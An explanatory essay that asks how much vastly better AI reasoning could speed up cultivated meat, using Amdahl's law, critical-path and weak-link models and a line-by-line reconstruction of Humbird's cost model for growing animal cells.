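# How physical limits constrain AI-accelerated science: the case of cultivated meat

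## Cultivated meat and the claim it tests

Companies make cultivated meat, also called cultured or lab-grown meat, by growing animal cells in tanks instead of raising and slaughtering animals. Diners in Singapore and the United States have bought and eaten it, but nobody has yet made it in large quantities at price parity, where it costs no more than the conventional meat it would replace.

Because of that gap, cultivated meat comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, responds to a claim its author often hears, that AI will "solve cultivated meat", so nobody who expects AI to go well needs to worry about farmed animals. The claim rests on an assumption common in forecasts of AI-driven science, that much better reasoning would make research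 proportionally faster. We can test that assumption on cultivated meat by asking how much sooner the technology would arrive if AI supplied vastly better reasoning.

A second essay on the same forum, *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, from March 2026, lists what the claim requires (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of work). Someone has to direct the AI to work on the problem. The remaining science has to work, factories have to scale up affordably, regulators have to move faster, legislators have to reverse existing bans and consumers have to want the product, all soon enough to matter to the animals. The essay gives illustrative odds for five of these steps: 95% for the science, 85% for manufacturing, 50% for regulators, 40% for politics and 70% for consumers. Multiplied together, they come to about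 11%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which the essay acknowledges is imperfect, and a commenter adds that bans and reversals can alternate for years before anything settles. The result is also a probability, not a speedup, which is the time a result would have taken without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. The list is still useful because it shows that most of the requirements are not scientific.

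Cultivated meat suits the test because researchers know what they are stuck on, and engineers have published detailed calculations of production costs that let outsiders see which assumptions matter most. The obstacles also differ in kind. Moulange and McAuliffe (2026), in *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, describe a conference panel at which company leaders had to choose between fast-track regulatory approval, a 100,000-litre tank and a massive drop in the cost of feeding the cells. Most chose the approval. A brilliant scientist could do a lot about the cost of feed, something about the tank and little about the wait for approval. One weakness of the case is that companies keep their cells, recipes and process data secret, so public information may lag behind what they know.

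### From a cell sample to a meal

Production starts with a biopsy, a small tissue sample taken from a live animal. Technicians isolate cells from it and derive a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing under controlled conditions. Ordinary animal cells stop dividing after a limited number of rounds, so most producers want a line that can divide indefinitely. Many companies also need cells that float freely in liquid instead of clinging to a surface, because floating cells can fill a large stirred tank. Creating and characterising a new line often takes 6 to 18 months, according to *Introduction to cultivated meat* by GFI APAC, the Asia-Pacific arm of the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. The company then freezes stocks of the line and can start every later batch from them.

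The cells grow in a culture medium, a liquid that supplies sugar, amino acids, salts and growth factors, which are proteins that signal cells to divide or specialise. Laboratories traditionally added fetal bovine serum, which comes from the blood of unborn calves. It is expensive, varies from batch to batch, and relies on the animal slaughter that cultivated meat is meant to avoid. Moulange and McAuliffe report that at least six companies have won approval for products made without it. They regard the remaining work as mostly optimisation, since each cell line tends to need its own recipe, which has to be cheap.

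A frozen vial holds far too few cells to fill a factory tank, so operators grow them in a small vessel, move them to a larger one, and repeat until they have enough to seed the production bioreactor, a sterile, stirred and aerated tank. *Scale-Up Economics for Cultured Meat* (Humbird, 2020) describes a process whose last tank holds 20,000 litres and yields two to three tons of cell slurry after several months in total.

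The arithmetic of doubling explains much of that wait. Humbird gives a typical animal cell a mass of about 1,500 picograms (trillionths of a gram) and a doubling time of 24 to 48 hours. A harvest of 2.5 tons then contains about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ cells, and one cell needs about 51 doublings to become that many:

2⁵¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁵

With no pauses or failures, 51 doublings take 51 to 102 days. Starting from a vial of ten million cells skips the first 23 doublings but still leaves four to eight weeks of growth. Yeast, which brewers and bakers also grow in large tanks, doubles in one to three hours.

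Growing cells use up the medium and release lactate and ammonia, which become toxic as they accumulate. GFI's *Bioprocess design* defines the two usual ways of running the tank. In fed-batch culture, the operator adds fresh medium as the cells multiply and empties the tank at the end. In perfusion, the operator continually replaces the liquid while keeping the cells in the tank, which lets them reach a higher density.

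Harvesting yields a wet mass of cells with no grain or shape. To make an unstructured product, such as mince or nuggets, the manufacturer can blend the cells with plant proteins and fats and form the mixture with ordinary food machinery. For a structured product, such as a steak or a chicken breast, the cells must also specialise into muscle and fat, and they need a scaffold to attach to and align along. The two routes can overlap. The UK's Food Standards Agency describes producers maturing cells on a scaffold to raise their protein content, then either detaching the cells or grinding them up with the scaffold. Any estimate of when cultivated meat will arrive depends on the product, because nuggets need little more than cheap cell mass, while steaks also need tissue engineering.

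### From one burger to a few menus

In 2013 Mark Post, a professor of vascular physiology at Maastricht University, presented a hamburger made from cultivated cattle cells. According to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026), it took two years and €250,000 to make, with much of the money coming from the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Three years later, the founder of the company now called Upside Foods flew to New York with cultivated chicken for two guests, who got half a nugget each. One of the guests, Friedrich, guesses in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026) that the meal cost about $15,000.

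In 2020, Singapore became the first country to approve a cultivated meat product, and restaurants and hawker centres there sold cultivated meat that same year, according to the encyclopedia article *Cultured meat*. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration completed its first consultation on cultivated meat, Upside's chicken, in November 2022 and had no further questions about the company's safety conclusion (FDA, 2022). The Department of Agriculture still had to approve the chicken for sale, and did so in 2023, according to *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch* (Ataman, 2026).

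Cultivated meat was barely on sale by the end of 2026. Singapore approved a thin-cut steak from the Israeli company Aleph Farms in August, but *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that its restaurant debut was planned for 2027. In the United States, Upside's chicken, which is blended with plant ingredients, was on eight menus by mid-November, according to VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week*.

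Observers draw opposite lessons from these thirteen years. The Week describes a sector in decline, while Friedrich, who founded GFI and advocates for the technology, stresses that costs have fallen by orders of magnitude. The two accounts are compatible, since costs did fall and annual investment in the sector fell by 93% between 2021 and 2025.

### What a cost model is

A techno-economic analysis, or cost model, is a calculation of what a product would cost to make in a specified plant, based on the costs of materials, equipment, labour and finance. The engineer starts from performance in the laboratory or a pilot plant, assumes certain improvements, designs a full-size plant on paper and calculates its costs.

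People easily mistake such a figure for something else, as they did with the 2013 burger. The €250,000, about $325,000 at the time, was the total spent, including the wages of the scientists and technicians who made the burger. In 2015 Post estimated a production cost of $65 per kilogram, which some observers converted to $11 per burger. Humbird later met entrepreneurs and investors who had concluded that the cost of growing animal cells had fallen 100,000-fold in two years. It had not, because the 2015 estimate was a projection for a plant that did not exist, and Post had not published its details.

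The cost per kilogram that a model produces therefore depends on its assumptions about how fast the cells grow and how much the medium and tanks cost. Estimates differ even for a simple steel tank. GFI's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* points out that Humbird's figure for a 20,000-litre bioreactor is $1.5 million, while the figure in a University of California, Davis model is $1 million.

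Humbird concluded that the economics would probably keep cultivated meat from being affordable as food. GFI's *Statement addressing TEA analyses* objects to treating early models as verdicts. Much of the public evidence comes from the drug industry, where the product is a protein the cells secrete and the cells themselves are a by-product. Engineers there spent decades trying to get more protein from less cell mass, whereas a meat company wants more cell mass, so the limits of drug-making cells may not apply to meat-making ones. GFI has a cause to defend, but its objection is a reasonable argument against reading a cost model as a forecast. The model can still serve as a list of conditions, which is the valuable part for a question about AI because one can ask whether better thinking would change each condition. The model can't show how long the change would take, which requires evidence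 from laboratories, building sites and regulators.

### Four kinds of bottleneck, and one assumption

Moulange and McAuliffe group the industry's obstacles by subject: science, cost, regulation, consumers and funding. Sorting them by what would remove them is more useful for measuring what reasoning can do.

A cognitive bottleneck is an obstacle that better planning, design or analysis would remove with today's equipment, money and laws, such as the difficulty of choosing which media to test. If a company can afford only 100 of 1,000 possible experiments, a better predictor picks the 100 most informative ones. A physical bottleneck is an obstacle set by how fast matter changes or how fast people can build things. The doubling time of a cell is one, because each of those experiments still has to wait for cells to divide. A regulatory bottleneck comes from approvals, safety reviews or bans.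 By June 2026 eight American states had banned the sale of cultivated meat, regardless of its taste or price.

The last kind is the capital bottleneck, which depends on the amount, price or availability of investment. Believer Meats had both American approvals and had built a plant that could make 12 million kilograms a year. Moulange and McAuliffe report that it was bankrupt by the end of 2025 and had allegedly failed to pay its builders $34 million.

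Real obstacles are often of more than one kind. For example, regulators want to see the production method a company will use at commercial scale, but the company needs the revenue from an approval to pay for that scale, so approval and funding depend on each other. Consumer acceptance is a somewhat separate issue. It strongly affects whether people eat fewer animals, but a company can reach price parity even if many shoppers refuse its product.

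The assumption under test, vastly better reasoning, means that AI can think at or above the level of the best experts, almost instantly and at almost no cost, while laboratories, plants, laws and funds are deliberately held fixed. This assumes stronger reasoning than the March 2026 essay does, whose AGI ranges from competent to expert. A commenter on that essay objects to holding institutions fixed, arguing that AI able to do the work of a 99th-percentile human very cheaply and in any number of copies would put almost everyone out of work and probably end the political system as we know it. On this view, assuming that regulators carry on as before is also a prediction, and an implausible one. The essay's author replies that institutions and tastes may resist change for a while, for instance if society insists that humans make the final decisions.

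The commenter's point is a strong objection to a forecast of the coming decades, but a weaker one to an attempt to isolate one variable. The way to test the claim that better reasoning speeds up research in proportion is to change only the reasoning. Anyone who also expects robots to build the plants, or AI to replace the agencies, can change those conditions and recalculate, but the extra speed then comes from the robots or the new agencies and needs its own evidence.

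## Fixing the finish line and the arithmetic of a partial speedup

Any estimate of how much sooner cultivated meat would arrive depends on what counts as arrival. At least four events could qualify, and they may be years apart.

One possible finish line is a laboratory process that could reach price parity. A team has a cell line, a medium and growth data good enough for a credible cost model to put a full-size plant at parity, but the process has run only in the laboratory. A working commercial plant is a harder target, because someone has to finance it, build it and run it batch after batch at the modelled cost. Legal sale means that a regulator in a particular country has cleared a particular product. This can happen before there is a commercial plant or price parity, as it did in Singapore and the United States, and a legislature can later reverse it. Measurable displacement of conventional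 meat means that people buy measurably less of it than they otherwise would have. A cheap cultivated nugget displaces no chicken if its buyers would have eaten a bean burger instead. Someone who cares about farmed animals wants displacement, but a scientific breakthrough may produce only the laboratory process.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives the same advice for any field, which is to define the outcome and then list the tasks that lead to it. One of his examples is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the folded shapes of proteins. It transformed the task of finding a protein's structure, but Jones judges that it did not by itself speed up drug design very much, because finding the structure is one step among many.

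The gap can be just as wide inside one laboratory. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, collected claims about how much AI speeds up research. One came from a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that customers order remotely. The company claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months, but to reach publication only about twice as fast, in one year instead of 1.96.

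### Amdahl's law

Simple arithmetic explains how such a large gain can shrink so much. Suppose a project takes a time T, and AI speeds up the work that fills a share p of that time by a factor of s. The accelerated part now takes pT/s, and the rest still takes (1 − p)T. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new one:

S = T / ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up half of the project (p = 0.5) and AI makes it instantaneous, the term p/s vanishes and S = 1/0.5 = 2. If p = 0.9 and s = 100, then S = 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. An unlimited s would raise that only to 10, because S can never exceed 1/(1 − p). Raising p to 0.95 while keeping s at 100 would raise S to about 16.8. Once AI is very fast at some tasks, using it for another task helps more than making it even faster at the old ones.

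The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made the argument without an equation, against computers with many processors working side by side. Housekeeping, the work of managing data, accounted for 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and it apparently had to be done in sequence. Amdahl thought engineers might halve the housekeeping but would probably never cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the speedup from extra processors to a factor of five to seven.

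Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a hypothetical three-year biomedical project. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten. Making the cognitive work 100 times faster cuts the project from 36 months to 12.2, a speedup of about 3. A tenfold speedup also requires robots that do the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster. The three months of waiting then make up 83% of the project, up from 8%.

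A similar calculation shows why the finish line matters. The durations below are invented, and for simplicity each stage starts when the previous one ends. "Thinking" means work that vastly better reasoning would make instant.

| Finish line | Months from the start | Of which thinking | Months with instant thinking | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory process | 60 | 40 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Commercial plant | 108 | 48 | 60 | 1.8 |
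| Legal sale of its output | 132 | 54 | 78 | 1.7 |
| Measurable displacement | 192 | 60 | 132 | 1.5 |

The same AI makes the project three times as fast if the finish line is a laboratory process, but one and a half times as fast if it is displacement. The time saved is nevertheless greater for displacement, at 60 months compared with 40. Quoting either the ratio for the laboratory process or the months saved for displacement can make AI sound powerful, so a useful estimate gives both numbers for the same finish line.

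### Where the law misleads

The p in the formula is a share of elapsed time, which can differ greatly from a share of cost or effort. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review at journals took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. If AI wrote the reviews instantly and the journals' queues stayed the same, authors would save a few hours out of four months.

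That example also casts doubt on how the same researchers divide up a project. They count every task except running experiments as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication. They surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, who reported projects in which these tasks took 73% of the time. With p = 0.73, the ceiling on the speedup is 3.7. But some of that 73% is spent waiting for other people, and better reasoning alone wouldn't remove that wait, so the ceiling on the speedup from reasoning is lower.

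Amdahl's law can also be too pessimistic, because it treats the unaccelerated part as fixed in length. A better plan can reduce the number of times a team has to wait for cells to divide. Suppose half of a project is thinking and the other half is ten successive rounds of cell culture. Instant thinking gives a speedup of 2. If better-chosen experiments also reach the answer in four rounds instead of ten, the project takes a fifth of its original time and the speedup is 5. In general,

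S = 1 / ((1 − p)q + p/s)

where q is the share of the unaccelerated time that the project still needs.

Optimists and pessimists about AI-driven science probably most need evidence on how small q can get. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a projection for automated laboratories that search for new materials and molecules, which attributes a factor of 5 to 20 to active learning, in which software chooses the experiments expected to be most informative. The factor may be smaller for cells. The same researchers point out that predicting cell behavior remains difficult, even for advanced models, without comprehensive data on how cells respond to disturbances, and collecting such data takes more experiments. AI can also add steps, since every hypothesis it produces needs a test before anyone can rely on it.

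Another objection, which Gustafson (1988) made in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, is that people who get a more powerful computer usually give it a bigger problem. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 with 1,024 processors, on programs whose sequential part took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. Amdahl's formula would allow only about 110 to 200. They exceeded this because they let the parallel part of the problem grow with the machine. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the contrast to AI agents, which can get through more routine problems in the same time without speeding up the novel parts of a task that still need a human.

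Applied to cultivated meat, Gustafson's point is that researchers with better AI might examine far more cell lines and recipes each year and end up with a better product. But reaching a given finish line is a job of roughly fixed size, so Amdahl's law is the right starting point for estimating when they will reach it.

### The critical path

Both versions of the formula assume that the steps happen one after another. When some of them overlap, the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, determines the finishing date.

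Imagine a company that needs 10 months to develop a medium, after which regulators take 12 months to review the product. Meanwhile, the company spends 4 months designing a plant and 15 months building it. The first production run takes 2 months and needs both the approval and the plant. The chain through the review lasts 10 + 12 + 2 = 24 months and the chain through the plant lasts 4 + 15 + 2 = 21, so the company finishes after 24 months, and the plant could be completed up to 3 months late without delaying it. Suppose that developing the medium and designing the plant are pure thinking, and that AI can do either or both instantly.

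| What AI makes instant | Chain through the review | Chain through the plant | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 21 | 24 |
| Plant design | 24 | 17 | 24 |
| Medium development | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| Both | 14 | 17 | 17 |

Instant plant design saves no time, because the finished plant just sits idle longer before approval. Instant medium development removes ten months of work but brings the finish forward by only three, because construction then takes longest. Making both instant gives a speedup of 24/17, or about 1.4. Amdahl's law overestimates this as 1.7 if p is set to 10/24, the fraction of the original critical path spent on thinking. To avoid this error, the longest chain has to be identified again after every change.

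Overlap also requires investors to fund construction before they know whether regulators will approve the product. If they insist on waiting for approval, construction has to follow the review and the project takes 10 + 12 + 15 + 2 = 39 months. Instant thinking then saves the full ten months, but the speedup is only 39/29, or about 1.3. A capital bottleneck can therefore lengthen a project without lengthening any single step, by preventing two steps from running at once.

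### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law that lets one input stand in for another. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat output as the joint product of many tasks, with a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. A simplified version has two inputs of equal weight, cognitive work C and physical work P:

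Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y can stand for research progress per year. If the amount of progress needed is fixed, doubling Y halves the time it takes. Aghion and colleagues focus on the case where ρ is below 0 and σ is therefore below 1. They call this a "weak link" production function because the scarcest inputs limit output.

Start with C = P = 1, which makes Y = 1, and let AI multiply the cognitive work by 100. The result depends almost entirely on σ. (At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of C × P.)

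| Elasticity σ | ρ | Output when C = 100 | Ceiling as C grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 50.5 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.3 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −3 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

The row for σ = 0.5 is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5 and s = 100. As Jones notes, the law is the special case in which ρ = −1, so using it assumes a specific degree to which thought can replace physical work. In cultivated meat, that degree probably varies from step to step. A simulation may replace some experiments on culture media, but not the steel in a tank.

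Jones reports estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median close to ρ = −1. The underlying study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. He also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. I find this more persuasive as evidence that σ is below 1 than as evidence for any particular value.

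Moving money between tasks can raise the speedup above what Amdahl's law gives. Jones considers a field where machines do tasks that account for a third of research spending, and supposes that the machines become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law with p = 1/3 gives a speedup of 1.5, but Jones gets 2.25, which is 1.5 × 1.5. The extra factor appears because the laboratory moves the freed third of its budget to the remaining tasks and can do 50% more of each. This works when money can buy more of the scarce input, such as technicians' time. Money can also buy more flasks of cells, but it doesn't make the cells double faster.

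Aghion and colleagues also ask how a superintelligence would affect the physical tasks. Output could grow explosively if it kept finding ways to make them more productive, but if natural laws cap their productivity, that cap eventually limits output. They contrast computers, which became about 10¹¹ times faster after the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has risen modestly and faces a thermodynamic limit. Most disagreement about AI and physical industries is about whether a given task is more like computing or power generation.

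A related objection is that weak-link models take the list of tasks as given. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this complaint about one such growth forecast. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) does keep the list fixed but allows new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor. Likewise, a cultivated meat company will always have to get its cells to divide, but it would no longer have to buy growth factors if its cell line didn't need them. Such a procedure strengthens the weak link itself, much as a better plan lowers q in the extended Amdahl's law.

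### How errors show in a finished estimate

Most of the common errors leave traces that a reader can spot without redoing the calculation.

- The finish line moves. The evidence concerns a laboratory process, the conclusion concerns meat sales, and the estimate names no product, price or country.
- The author multiplies the speedups of successive stages. A tenfold speedup in the laboratory and a threefold one in construction can't make the whole project 30 times faster. If the steps and their order stay the same, the overall speedup can never exceed the largest speedup of any stage. Factors multiply only when they act on the same stretch of time, as when a team needs half as many rounds and each round takes half as long.
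- The value of p comes from a payroll, a budget or a survey of working hours, and the estimate contains no calendar dates.
- The stages add up to more time than comparable projects have really taken, which means that some of them overlapped. An author who then subtracts the time saved on every stage will promise too much.
- Throughput passes for speed. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times the manual rate, by handling 16 samples in parallel. No single reaction had to run faster for that. An estimate that turns experiments per month into an earlier date should explain why the experiments didn't have to wait for each other's results.
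- The number of experiments is the same with AI as without it. This error makes the speedup too small. The opposite error is to drop experiments without explaining where the information they would have supplied now comes from.
- The claimed speedup is very large and the estimate doesn't list what remains. A 50-fold speedup leaves only 2% of the original time, which for a ten-year project is about ten weeks. By the doubling times given earlier, growing a single harvest from a frozen vial takes four to eight of them.

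## Reading a cost model line by line: Humbird's analysis

David Humbird, an engineer who consults on industrial biotechnology, published his cost model as a long report in 2020 and a condensed journal paper in 2021, with funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Both give the same main totals, but the report shows more of the working.

Humbird estimated the cost of growing a kilogram of wet animal cells, about 70% water, in a mature industry making 100,000 metric tons a year. That output is about 0.03% of the world's meat, or 10 kilograms a year for each of ten million people. The product is an unflavoured slurry, so the model applies to foods like nuggets but not to steaks.

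### A cell made to specification

Little public information exists on the metabolism of the cells that meat companies use, so Humbird modelled an abstract mammalian cell. He drew mostly on research into Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cells, which drug companies use to make antibodies. The model cell floats freely and weighs 3,000 picograms, which is twice the typical mass given earlier but in the middle of the mammalian range. A 5,000-picogram cell would lower the final cost by only about 5%. The model cell doubles every 24 hours, which is at the fast end of the usual range. GFI's *Optimizing cultivated meat techno-economics* (2025) still lists the dry mass and composition of cells among the inputs for which modellers need better data.

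Metabolism matters far more. Fast-dividing animal cells waste much of their food, a pattern called the Warburg effect. They turn glucose into lactate even when they have enough oxygen to burn it completely, and they break down the amino acid glutamine for energy, which releases ammonia. Humbird's wild-type cell, one with its natural metabolism, releases 1.77 molecules of lactate and uses 0.13 molecules of glutamine for every molecule of glucose it uses. He lowers these figures to 0.50 and 0.025 for his improved cell, so each gram of new cells produces 91% less lactate and 94% less ammonia.

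Humbird got these improved values by working out how wasteful a cell could be without poisoning a full 20,000-litre tank. He didn't measure them in a real cell. Drug companies have ways to make cells less wasteful, such as selecting cells that take lactate back up or adding a gene for an enzyme that turns ammonia into glutamine. But Humbird judges that even CHO cells, after more than sixty years of development, are probably not efficient enough for cheap cell mass. All of his headline costs assume this problem is already solved.

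### Why one cell stops at 7 grams per litre and the other at 110

Cell density, the mass of cells in each litre of liquid, determines how much meat a tank can produce. In fed-batch culture, nothing removes the ammonia that the cells excrete, so it accumulates until growth slows. In published studies, this happens at 2 to 10 millimoles of ammonia per litre, depending on the cell line. Humbird uses 5, and ends each batch at that concentration because starting a new one earns more than continuing to grow the cells slowly.

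His reaction equations imply that the wild-type cell releases about 0.95 millimoles of ammonia per gram of new wet cells, and the improved cell about 0.056. A production batch lasts for two doublings, so three quarters of the cells at the end are new. The final density is roughly

(ammonia limit ÷ ammonia per gram of new cells) ÷ 0.75

Wild type: (5 ÷ 0.95) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 7 grams per litre

Improved: (5 ÷ 0.056) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 119 grams per litre

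Humbird's full simulation also tracks the liquid that operators add during the batch. In the paper, it gives 7 grams per litre for the wild-type cell and 110 for the improved cell, which the long report rounds to 120. In a tank with 16,000 litres of liquid, the wild-type cell yields about 110 kilograms and the improved cell about 1,850. Starting with fewer cells and letting them double six times doesn't help the wild type. It then stops at 5.4 grams per litre, because the ammonia depends on how much new mass has grown.

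The maximum cell density also depends heavily on the chosen ammonia limit. If a cell line tolerated only 2 millimoles of ammonia, even the improved cell would reach only around 48 grams per litre. A tolerance of 10 millimoles would double the wild type's density, but only to 14 grams per litre.

Ammonia is one of several limits. The table gives the highest density that each allows in a 20,000-litre tank.

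| Limit | Threshold in the model | Highest density (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia, wild-type cell | 5 millimoles per litre | 7 |
| Oxygen, when the tank gets air | Caps on gas flow and stirring | About 50 |
| Ammonia, improved cell | 5 millimoles per litre | 110 |
| Carbon dioxide, when the tank gets 90% oxygen | 100 millibars | 110 |
| Viscosity | Cells fill 25% of the volume | 258 |

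Viscosity sets the absolute limit on cell density, because once cells fill more than about a quarter of the culture volume, they collide so often that the liquid thickens sharply.

The oxygen limit comes from the fragility of the cells. Oxygen dissolves poorly in water, so operators blow bubbles through the tank and stir it. Yeast and bacteria tolerate this well, but animal cells have no rigid wall, and the shear forces from a bubble bursting at the surface can kill them. The rate at which oxygen enters the liquid is

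transfer rate = k × (saturated concentration − actual concentration)

where k rises with the gas flow and the stirring power. Humbird caps the gas at 6 millimetres per second and the stirring at the power where the smallest eddies are about as wide as a cell. With k capped, the remaining option is to raise the saturated concentration by using 90% oxygen instead of air. The plant can make this gas on site for less than 20 cents per kilogram of cells.

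### Why carbon dioxide limits larger tanks

Oxygen-enriched gas supplies more oxygen to the cells but doesn't remove more carbon dioxide. Cells release roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they consume, and the same bubbles have to carry it away. A more efficient metabolism barely changes this ratio, so the genetic improvements that solve the ammonia problem don't prevent carbon dioxide from building up.

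The problem is worse in larger tanks. Because the gas speed is capped, the amount of gas that can pass through a tank depends on its cross-section. A tank of the same shape with ten times the volume has a cross-section only 4.6 times as large (10^(2/3)), so each litre of liquid gets 46% as much gas and can support about 46% as many cells. Humbird's long report gives rough ceilings on cell density of 150 grams per litre at 20,000 litres and 70 at 200,000, nearly the same ratio. The 150 is higher than the density he uses in the cost calculation.

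Engineers normally build larger tanks because they cost less per litre. Humbird puts an installed 20,000-litre bioreactor at $1.5 million, or $75 per litre, and a 200,000-litre one at $6.8 million, or $34 per litre. The larger tank costs 45% as much per litre, but its cell density is lower by roughly the same proportion, so the tank cost per kilogram of cells hardly changes. In the full model, the cheapest size is 50,000 litres, which is only slightly cheaper than 20,000. At the time, nobody grew animal cells in tanks larger than 25,000 litres.

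This limit is partly precautionary. The only way around it in a bubbled tank is to blow in gas faster, possibly fast enough to kill the cells, but Humbird notes that some researchers suspect the recommended caps on gas and stirring are stricter than necessary. Testing that requires simulations, then experiments with cells in real equipment.

Humbird also estimated how much slow growth, small tanks and scarce oxygen would raise the cost of baker's yeast, which factories already make cheaply. His model of an ordinary yeast plant gives a cost of $0.57 per kilogram of wet yeast. He then slowed the yeast to one doubling a day, capped the tanks at 20,000 litres and cut the oxygen supply to what animal cells can tolerate. With about the same capital cost, the plant now made a tenth as much yeast, at $3.87 per kilogram. Neil Dullaghan and Linch Zhang of Rethink Priorities, whose *Cultured meat* compares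 three cost models, think animal cells are unlikely to get below that figure. Even the slowed yeast has two cost advantages over animal cells, since it lives on molasses and ammonia and doesn't need a clean room.

### Rebuilding the $37

The fed-batch plant has 24 production tanks of 20,000 litres, fed by a series of smaller ones. Each batch grows for about 48 hours, and draining, cleaning and refilling bring the cycle to 57 hours. If the plant runs all year without a failed batch, it completes about 3,700 batches and makes 6.8 million kilograms of cells. For the industry to make 100,000 tons a year, it would need 15 such plants, costing $328 million each, or almost $5 billion in total.

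Humbird's long report gives these costs per kilogram, with the perfusion plant alongside:

| Cost line | Fed-batch | Perfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Macronutrients (glucose and amino acids) | $19.08 | $18.39 |
| Growth factors | $3.13 | $2.78 |
| Consumables | $0.85 | $4.56 |
| Utilities | $0.94 | $0.98 |
| Labour | $1.45 | $1.99 |
| Capital charge | $7.00 | $13.97 |
| Maintenance | $1.92 | $3.84 |
| Insurance | $2.40 | $4.79 |
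| Total | $36.79 | $51.29 |

The fed-batch figure consists of about $19 for macronutrients, $3 for growth factors, $3 for consumables, utilities and labour, and a little under $12 for capital and the costs that follow from it.

Almost all of the $19 pays for amino acids, since glucose costs about 10 cents per kilogram of cells. A kilogram of wet cells requires about 260 grams of amino acids at an average price of roughly $73 per kilogram. Humbird predicts each price from a curve that he fitted to the existing market:

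log₁₀(price in $ per kg) = 3.65 − 0.563 × log₁₀(tons produced per year)

On the price curve, doubling the production of an amino acid lowers its price by about a third. For example, the industry would need 4,440 tons of glutamine a year, and at that volume the curve gives a price of about $39 per kilogram. Each kilogram of cells takes 44 grams of glutamine, which adds $1.72 to its cost.

The price the curve gives depends on what counts as the product. Factories already make 2.3 million tons of lysine a year for animal feed, and at that volume the curve gives a price of little more than $1 per kilogram. Humbird uses $61 because feed-grade lysine may contain too much arsenic, lead or other foreign matter for cell culture, so he treats a purer grade as a new product with annual sales of 2,000 tons. This assumption is reasonable, but the largest line in the model depends on it, and there is no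 market price to check it against. An industry making 0.03% of the world's meat would also need more than the current production of 10 of the 19 amino acids it buys.

Growth factors are very expensive by weight, and Humbird prices one of them, TGF-β, at almost $19 million per kilogram. But the whole industry would need only 1.7 kilograms of it a year, which would add 33 cents to the cost of each kilogram of cells. He assumes that cells don't use growth factors up, so the plant replaces only what it loses when it empties a tank, though he says this is almost certainly wrong. The error has little effect on the total cost because the price per kilogram of protein falls steeply as the quantity rises. Total spending rises only with the 0.139th power of the quantity, so using ten times as much would raise it by 38%.

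### The capital line

The plant's direct cost, meaning equipment, installation and buildings, is $178 million. Engineering and construction fees add 60%, which makes $285 million, and contractor's fees and contingencies add another 15%, which makes $328 million. To turn this sum into a yearly cost, Humbird uses the standard formula for repaying an investment in equal instalments:

annual charge = investment × i / (1 − (1 + i)^(−n))

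Here i is the yearly return that investors require and n is the number of years the plant has to pay for itself. With i = 7.5% and n = 10, the fraction is 14.6%, so the charge is $47.8 million a year. Dividing that by 6.8 million kilograms gives $7 per kilogram. Yearly maintenance at 4% of the investment and insurance at 5% add $4.32, for a total of $11.32.

The text of the journal paper contains two slips. It gives the direct cost as $94 million, which would lead to a total investment of only $173 million. The paper's table has the correct direct cost, $178 million. According to the long report, the $94 million covers only the main process equipment and leaves out $36 million for supporting equipment, such as the oxygen plant, and $48 million for buildings. The text also equates the $48 million annual charge with about $12 per kilogram, but the $12 includes maintenance and insurance, and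 it is slightly high because it is a sum of rounded entries.

If investors wanted 15% a year, the formula's capital charge would rise from $7 to about $9.60 per kilogram. If they recovered their money over 20 years, the charge would fall to about $4.70. The formula doesn't account for the time before the first sale. Two years of construction financed at 7.5% a year would raise the charge by 16%, or about $1.10 per kilogram.

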